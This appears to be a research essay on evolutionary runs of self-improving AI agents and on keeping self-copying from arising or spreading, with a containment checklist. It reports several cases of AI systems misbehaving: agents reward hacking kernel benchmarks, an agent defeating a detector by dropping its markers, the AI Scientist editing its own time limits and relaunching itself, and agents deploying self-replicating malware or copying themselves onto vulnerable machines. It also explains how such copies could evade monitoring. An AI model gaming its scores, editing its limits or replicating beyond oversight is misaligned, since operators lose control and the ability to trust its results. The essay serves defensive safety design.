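A run can change behaviour that its score does not measure. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues reported an example in September 2026 in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best score so far on data hidden from that agent. Over eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the best score from 0.703 to 0.778.

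The team then tested agents from this lineage on a kind of task that was not used in selection. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The team counted a kernel as reward hacking if it appeared more than 2% faster by itself but lost over half of its speed-up, or crashed, when used to train a real model. The test covered 38 combinations of kernel and training program.

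| Agent | Reward hacking | Combinations out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Best agent after 47 rewrites | 39% | 15 |
| Best agent after 85 rewrites | 32% | 12 |
| Agent developed by people over two years | 39% | 15 |

An unmeasured trait therefore changed along the lineage, in this case for the better. The strength of the evidence depends on which combinations changed between the first and last agents. If nine stopped counting as reward hacking and none started, chance would produce such a one-sided result only 0.4% of the time. If 15 stopped and six started, chance would produce it about 8% of the time. The gap of three between the final agent and the human-designed one could easily be luck.

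Srikanth and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the decline in reward hacking. It may have been an instruction in the final agent's prompts to prefer robust solutions because hidden data will decide the score. Selection on hidden data could favour such an instruction because it helps the agent score higher, so the decline is not evidence of persistence pressure.

Measuring hacking in the rejected rewrites as well would help find the cause. If rewrites generally hack less than the agents they came from, whether or not the run accepts them, the model that writes them is probably responsible. If accepted rewrites hack less than rejected ones, selection is probably involved. That difference would suggest persistence pressure only if it remained between rewrites with equal scores, which is unlikely in AIDE² because it accepts a rewrite only for a higher score.

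#### Traits that spread alongside useful ones

When the run accepts an agent, all of its code survives. A useless or harmful feature can therefore spread because it sits beside a useful one, which biologists call hitch-hiking. The final AIDE² agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing solutions with lucky scores. When the team replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. The rule probably survived because of other changes in the same code. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the agent improve performance and which, if any, are unused leftovers.

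Comparing candidates with equal scores screens out features that spread because they were inherited with something that raises the score, but not features that were inherited with something that helps agents persist. Suppose an agent with change-tolerant code happens to have an unusually polite prompt, and its 40 descendants inherit both. In the log, polite agents will have more descendants. But all 40 inherited this combination from the same ancestor, so they provide about as much evidence as one agent.

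The experimenter should count how many times a trait arose independently. A better check is to remove the trait from some agents, add it to unrelated ones, and see whether survival changes.

#### Drift indices

A drift index measures how far a system has moved from its starting point. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, developed one for a language model that repeatedly revises its own answers. Their Goal Drift Index compares each new answer with the original:

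index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in format + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

The index's weights were fitted to examples that people had labelled as drift, and revision stops if the index passes 0.44. On 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks, the average index for each type of task was between 0.32 and 0.35.

The index can flag a change that needs checking, but it cannot identify selection, because SAHOO has no population in which only some candidates survive. The index may also rise a lot when a correct answer replaces a wrong one and barely move when a one-word change does harm. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss a problem that was there from the start.

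The evidence for SAHOO's safeguards is weak. The experiments had no unmonitored model for comparison, so they do not show that the safeguards reduced drift. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer (27.5% and 91.5%) and for the number of tasks used for calibration (six and 18).

In an evolutionary run, a drift index would be more useful as one of the logged traits. The experimenter could calculate it for every candidate and check whether, among candidates with equal scores, those that had drifted further lasted longer.

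### When runs are few and expensive

An experimenter needs about 250 independent candidates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 75% survival within a run. About 30 per group are enough for a difference between 90% and 60%. Close relatives are not independent, so a run that includes them needs more candidates.

Comparisons between runs are limited more strictly, by the number of runs. Srikanth and colleagues compared two agents in the role of rewriter, with three runs for each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the team considered the result inconclusive but too expensive to settle with more runs. Even if the two agents were equally good, all three runs with one would outscore all three with the other 10% of the time, counting splits in either direction. With four runs for each agent, that falls to 3%.

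More runs also guard against being misled by an unusual result. Rechtsteiner and Bedau used at least ten for each mutation rate. In the first set of 20 Geb runs that Channon describes, two populations nearly died out and another evolved agents that never reproduced. Any one of those three runs, seen alone, would have given the wrong impression of Geb.

If the budget allows only a few runs, the experimenter can use simulations to estimate how often the analysis would miss a real advantage. They can give a random label a 10% advantage in 1,000 shadow runs and count how many times the analysis detects it. If it detects the advantage in only 300 runs, finding no advantage in the real run is weak evidence that there isn't one of that size.

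### What would rule out persistence pressure

An experiment cannot show that persistence pressure is exactly zero, but it can set an upper limit. The best evidence would be that carriers and non-carriers with equal scores survive equally often, become parents equally often and have equally viable children. Changing each rule should also make no difference to how the trait spreads at equal scores. The analysis must be able to detect an advantage large enough to matter.

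How large an advantage has to be to matter depends on the length of the run. Suppose the analysis finds no advantage for a trait but can't rule out one of up to 2% per generation. If 10% of candidates have the trait at the start, a 2% advantage would raise that to about 12% after ten generations and 45% after 100, so the result would be reassuring for a short run but not for a long one.

Reading the code can rule out some sources of selection for survival without any statistics. If every candidate has the same lifetime and the choice of parents depends only on accurate scores, only the share of children that survive still needs testing.

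These limits apply only to traits that some candidates had and the experimenter measured correctly. If no agent in the run tried to copy itself, the experimenter cannot tell from the log whether the rules would have favoured one that did. To find out, the experimenter would have to add a harmless stand-in, such as an agent that tries to write a marked file into a mock archive. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test could escape detection, so the experimenter should also measure behaviour during normal operation. The experimenter would have to test again after changing the retention rule or the underlying model.

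## How to keep self-copying from arising and spreading

Most evolutionary runs don't need self-copying, so a designer can usually remove it without much harm to the search. Persistence pressure is harder to remove, because it can come from the same rules that make the search work. A candidate can copy itself only if the system executes its code and that code can write where another candidate's code will be, so removing either condition prevents self-copying.

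Some runs need the capabilities that make self-copying possible. Agents have to execute code and write files to do their tasks, and digital soups exist partly to study copying. These runs need internal rules that give candidates as little control over copying as possible, and external barriers that contain anything that copies itself anyway.

### Copying that only the run can do

When an agent writes its own successor, it may seem that the agent has to do the copying too. But the agent only needs to decide what to change. The run can handle the rest:

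1. It puts a fresh copy of the parent's stored code in a closed workspace.
2. It starts the parent, which edits that copy.
3. It stops the parent and takes out a list of the changes. Then it deletes the workspace.
4. It applies the changes to another fresh copy, and rejects any change to files outside the agent's own code.
5. It tests the result and decides whether to add it to the archive.

A parent that fills the workspace with extra copies of itself gains nothing, because the run keeps only one list of changes and deletes everything else.

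Having the system do the copying barely limits the search, since the parent can still propose any change to its own code. In the polynomial soup, programs even solved more tasks this way. A stricter design, in which one fixed agent writes every child, probably hurts performance, since the fixed-editor version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse than the full one.

A designer can also remove the other condition by making candidates pure data. The image-classifier designs that Real and colleagues evolved were lists of choices about a network's layers, and such a list can't do anything by itself. Ray objected to this approach because a fixed set of genes limits what can evolve. That limit matters little for tuning a network, but it rules out most of what people want from evolved agents, such as new tools.

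Removing variation would be a poor alternative. No search works without it, and removing it might not stop evolution once programs copy themselves. Ray reports that Tierra populations of a certain complexity could keep changing without random bit flips or faulty instructions, because the parasites copied inaccurately and moved pieces of code from one program to another.

Blocking write access didn't prevent parasites in Tierra, because programs could still run their neighbours' code. Similarly, an agent might rely on a tool that another agent left in a shared folder. It would then score well with that folder and fail without it. To avoid this, researchers can test each agent in a workspace that contains only what its children will inherit. That would also block the useful borrowing in the Mendel Gödel Machine, unless researchers provide read-only copies of other agents' records and log which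 agents use them.

### Scores and rules that candidates cannot edit

One Darwin Gödel Machine agent cheated on the test for invented tool results without tampering with the hidden detector. The detector looked for special markers that the agent's own code wrote into the log, so the agent could defeat it by no longer writing them.

Controlling the evidence the scorer uses is stronger protection than hiding the scorer. The program that carries out the agent's tool calls could keep the logs, outside the agent's code. Agents in this system study their logs to find improvements, but a read-only copy is enough for that.

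The same reasoning applies to the rules for keeping candidates and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these rules fixed mainly because evolving them too could take exponentially more computation. They also think a fixed search process might hold back a self-improving system in the long run. There is little sign of this so far, since hyperagents that wrote their own rule for choosing parents did no better than those using the handmade one.

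Lin and colleagues warn that a self-modifying agent can also change the safeguards inside it. Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable component that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. The easiest way to make it unmodifiable is probably to run it on a separate machine that the agents can't access. A protected section of a shared codebase stays protected only if every edit leaves it unchanged.

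### Limits on growth

Published agent runs often have time limits, but a time limit alone does little to stop self-copying. If a program starts a copy of itself every minute, and every copy does the same, there will be 1,024 copies after ten minutes, long before a one-hour limit stops the first one. A cap of 50 processes would stop the growth within six minutes. Both limits have to apply to the sandbox as a whole, since a program could otherwise get more time and memory by starting another process.

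Even with a limit on children per agent, one family can fill the archive. If the limit is ten, an agent can still have 100 grandchildren and 1,000 great-grandchildren. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to the whole family. In a run that starts with one agent, every candidate belongs to the same family, so the designer has to start counting families at a later point, for example by treating each of the first agent's children as the start of a separate one.

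This limit makes the search less effective. If no branch may hold more than a quarter of the archive and one branch is the best, at least three-quarters of the places go to worse branches.

A limit that candidates share can also change what selection favours. A mathematical biologist writing on the Substack alexwasburne applies a rule from ecology to AI tools: among species competing for the same scarce resource, the one that can still reproduce at the lowest level of that resource wins. So if self-copying programs share one pool of memory, shrinking the pool may not remove them, and may just favour the ones that need the least memory.

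Giving each candidate a separate allowance avoids this, because a candidate that uses less of its allowance leaves nothing extra for its descendants. However, this can leave capacity idle. If each of 80 agents has ten processor-hours and half finish after two, 320 hours go unused.

Removal should also be outside the agents' control. In Tierra, programs could influence how soon the reaper reached them. An agent run would have the same problem if it sent agents a shutdown request and waited for them to finish. It should instead end the whole sandbox from outside, at a time the agents can't change. This may destroy unfinished work, but little is lost if the run saves results regularly.

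### What kept Tierra's programs in

Ray worried that programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses or worms, which could be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. Tierra's programs use instructions that only the simulator can execute, so the real computer treats them as data. Ray considered them no more dangerous than a text file.

This argument still works for digital soups, as long as the simulated language has no instruction that can access files or the network. BFF's instructions, for example, can change only the two programs being run.

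Ray later proposed running a much larger Tierra on volunteers' computers across the internet, as a kind of nature reserve for digital organisms. Programs would move between machines in search of idle processor time but would still run only inside the simulator, so a bigger network doesn't make escape easier. The run is harder to stop, though, because someone has to stop it on every machine, and a population left running on one machine could spread back to the rest.

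The argument doesn't hold for agents. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine is ordinary Python code that would work on almost any computer with access to a suitable language model, so containing it requires something outside the code, such as a sandbox.

Ray also thought the danger of viruses might never arise, because random changes to real machine code almost always break it. Language models have largely removed that protection. In the full version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, about half of the new agents could still edit code after their parents had rewritten them.

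The agent still needs a model. If the model runs on a company's servers, each copy of the agent needs a credential to use it, and the company can cancel that credential. But according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic has warned of replicators that would use stolen credentials to run on commercial AI services. Other replicators would carry a smaller model with them.

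### How well current models can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures this with RepliBench. The benchmark's 20 tests cover separate skills that replication would require, in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto a machine, and staying there.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages.

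AISI considered success in the real world unlikely at that point, because the tests were simplified and a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. For example, a model with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

More recent experiments tested the whole sequence. In May 2026, Palisade Research reported that models could break into a vulnerable machine and install a working copy of an AI agent on it. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6–19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in up to 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% and GPT-5.4 33%, but both copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. A successful copy could then repeat the process.

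Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the models replicated because the researchers told them to, on machines deliberately made vulnerable. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, described the result in the article as "a worm with a planner attached".

A population of such copies grows only if each one makes more than one working copy, on average, before somebody removes it. That takes just over three attempts per copy at a 33% success rate, and about 17 at 6%. Either faster removal or a lower success rate can therefore stop the spread, even if some attempts still succeed.

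Anthropic published further tests on October 12, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread a small model across all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and across seven in the other. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. The devices also had deliberately exposed connections.

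Smaller models could do parts of the job. For instance, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. But no other open-weight model Anthropic tested completed the whole sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

Speed was another obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports that 15 cheap Android TV boxes together ran a medium-sized model at 0.39 tokens per second. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes, and Anthropic estimated that setting up on one new host would take days. Two million such boxes would provide only about as much computing power as 40 H100 processors.

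Anthropic projected from past progress that a model with around 30 billion parameters could become capable enough to self-replicate by the end of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic also warned that there would be no central point from which to switch off such replicators.

These experiments measure the ability to self-copy under favourable conditions. None of them involved selection, and selection cannot act on exact copies of a model's weights because they don't differ. However, Palisade's agents also copied their prompt and harness, and a copy that could rewrite either one might pass the change on to its own copies.

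The results mean that someone planning an evolutionary run can no longer safely rely on agents being unable to copy themselves as a form of containment. An agent built on a strong current model may be able to copy itself if it can reach a poorly secured machine, even if it did not evolve that skill during the run.

### Sandboxes, networks and credentials

Zhang and colleagues ran every Darwin Gödel Machine agent in an isolated sandbox with strict limits on time and resources. The agents had limited network access and couldn't change the host computer. The team monitored code changes, kept a complete record of each lineage, and did not use the evolved agents in real software projects. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, although the agents' main task gave them no obvious reason to leave the sandbox.

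The agents had some network access, presumably because their language models ran on the providers' servers. Operators can make this connection safer by placing a relay outside the sandbox. The agent sends text to the relay, which forwards the request to one approved model and returns the answer. The relay holds the credential, so the agent never has a key that would work elsewhere. Stopping the relay cuts off every agent from the model at once.

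Such a run can't include tasks that need the live internet. For most coding tasks, the designer can store the necessary software in the sandbox beforehand.

Giving each agent a separate machine isn't enough to prevent self-copying if the agents can reach one another. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment with three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They had to port a shared program to another programming language, but had conflicting goals. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic had designed the test to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use.

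A conflict over shared work was apparently enough to make these agents copy themselves, although no evolutionary run had selected them for doing so. Candidates in an evolutionary run also compete, for places in the archive, so they should have no shared workspace and no network connection to each other.

Monitoring network traffic is less useful for detecting agents that copy only their scaffold than for detecting models that copy their own weights. According to TechRadar, Anthropic pointed out that a replicator carrying its own weights would send files of several gigabytes to each new device, which defenders could notice. An agent's scaffold is mostly text and could be thousands of times smaller, so its transfer could easily be mistaken for normal traffic.

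### Stopping a run that has got out of hand

Even simple software can spread against its makers' wishes. In 1982, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox PARC, a research centre in California, described experiments with programs they called worms. A worm ran in several pieces on idle computers in the building. If one piece stopped, the others found another idle computer and loaded a replacement.

One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. By morning, computers all over the building had crashed. They suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted and crashed every machine it was loaded onto, so the worm kept searching for another machine. Restarting a crashed computer only made it available to the worm again, and some machines were in locked rooms.

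The worm had a built-in emergency stop. A special message sent over the network shut down every piece without the researchers having to find them first, but it left about 100 crashed machines behind.

This kind of stop signal would be much less reliable in an evolving population. The code that responded to the signal was part of the worm, so a copying error could have disabled that code. If a designer repeatedly used the signal to thin out a population of self-copying programs, selection would favour the ones that didn't respond. An evolutionary run needs a stop that doesn't depend on the candidates' code, such as shutting down the machines or the relay.

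The AI Scientist, a 2024 system from Sakana AI, uses language models to write and run machine-learning experiments. In one run, it wrote experiment code that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew out of control until a person stepped in. In another, it saved its work so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to extend the limit by editing the code.

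The relaunched program copied itself in the sense used here, but showed no sign of inherited changes or selection. The relaunching looks like an ordinary programming error, and a process cap would have stopped it automatically. The attempts to extend the time limit show why such limits should be outside the code a candidate can edit. Sakana's researchers recommended strict sandboxing, including restricted internet access and limits on storage.

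The designer should decide before the run starts what will trigger a stop. One simple check is to compare the number of existing candidates with the number the run has logged. An extra candidate means either a logging error or a copy that the run did not make, and both are good reasons to pause. The check uses very few resources and does not require understanding the candidates' code.

#### Deleting what the run saved

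Stopping the processes does not delete the population. Once a new type of program had copied itself accurately, Tierra saved it to disk with the name of its immediate ancestor, so Ray could reconstruct the whole family tree. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also lets researchers trace ancestry, as well as return to an earlier agent.

Every saved program can run again, so a deletion rule has to cover the archive, backups, abandoned workspaces and any later runs that started from a saved candidate. Researchers who want to study a dangerous trait can keep its code encrypted on a machine without the software needed to run it.

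Going back to an earlier version removes self-copying only if that version predates it. If agent 12 is the first to carry hidden copying code and someone notices the code in agent 60, returning to agent 50 may restore it, because agent 50 may also descend from agent 12. The investigator has to trace the code back to its first carrier and check all of that agent's descendants.

If agents can borrow from other families, as in the Mendel Gödel Machine, even that isn't enough, and the investigator has to search every stored agent for the code itself. The task is harder still when agents update their model's weights. Lin and colleagues note that nobody can precisely reverse a change to weights the way one can undo an edit to text, so the run should save a complete copy of the weights before each change.

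Once agents' code is published, it is impossible in practice to delete every copy, so any search for unwanted copying code has to happen before the release. Zhang and colleagues planned to release their agents' code and full history, except for components that grant elevated access to a computer. Such a release is valuable because it lets others check the work.

### Rules on replicators

The closest earlier model for such precautions is the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* for nanotechnology, which grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The participants included K. Eric Drexler and Ralph Merkle, who had written about machines that could build copies of themselves from individual molecules.

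The first principle in the June 2000 version was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discouraged evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems and asked for replicators to leave audit trails. One suggested safeguard was to make devices depend on a fuel that does not exist in nature. An agent that can reach a language model only through the run's relay depends on that relay in a similar way.

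The book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* goes further and argues that most devices should not replicate at all. Medical nanodevices made in a factory would be simpler, smaller and more efficient than ones that also had to copy themselves. The book also says regulators would be unlikely ever to approve a medical device that could replicate, evolve or mutate inside a patient.

The guidelines can't transfer directly to AI runs, because they accept replication under controlled conditions and try to prevent evolution, whereas most AI runs need evolution but not self-replication. A designer can still address the guidelines' main concern by preventing candidates from copying themselves. This also achieves, within one run, the central control over reproduction that Müller and colleagues want for AI in general. Only digital soups and similar experiments need both replication and evolution, and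 the guidelines' emphasis on a sealed environment suits these well.

The sixth draft of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) described accepting responsibility for a new technology's risks as "not optional". But the guidelines had no legal force, and the machines they covered, unlike evolutionary AI runs, did not exist.

Rules for AI mostly treat self-replication as a dangerous ability of a finished model. The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act, for example, lists models making copies of themselves among the risks that the most capable general-purpose models might pose. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing the duties of developers of those models in August 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also treated self-replication without human involvement as a serious risk in their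 policies.

A rule of this kind may miss an evolutionary run that gives a fairly weak model control over copying. It may also apply to a capable model that can't copy anything in its run.

In March 2024, AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement in Beijing that comes closer to covering the run itself. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems with similar or greater abilities, without explicit human approval and assistance.

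A strict reading would forbid the Darwin Gödel Machine, because no person approves each new agent, while a loose one would let a single approval at the start cover all 80. A workable rule might let one approval cover a fixed number of copies inside a sealed environment, and require a new approval for a larger run, a change to the search rules, or a release. The designer would have to state in advance how many copies the run needs.

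### A checklist by kind of run

The Foresight Institute wrote the fourth version of its guidelines as self-assessment scorecards for developers. A similar checklist for evolutionary runs can set more requirements as candidates gain more control over copying. A run that fits several rows of the checklist should meet the requirements in all of them.

| Kind of run | Inside the run | Around the run | Stopping and deletion |
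|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates are settings or designs that do nothing by themselves | The run makes every copy | Ordinary computer security | No special rule |
| The run copies programs and executes them | Candidates can't write to the tests or the archive; caps on processes, memory and time | Sandbox with no network | End the sandbox after each test; compare the candidates with the log |
| Programs in a digital soup copy themselves | A simulated language that can't reach files or the network; fixed total memory | One machine, or a list of every machine in use | Stop the simulator everywhere; include saved programs in any deletion |
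| Agents write their own successors | The run applies the changes to a clean copy; scorer, records and selection rules stay outside the agents' code; each agent has its own allowance | No network except a relay to one model; no connections between agents | Cut off the relay; trace an unwanted trait to its first carrier and through all backups |
| Agents can edit the search rules or use the open internet | A person approves each rule change; an outside limit on the total number of agents | Short-lived credentials and a list of permitted sites | Rehearse a complete stop before the run begins |
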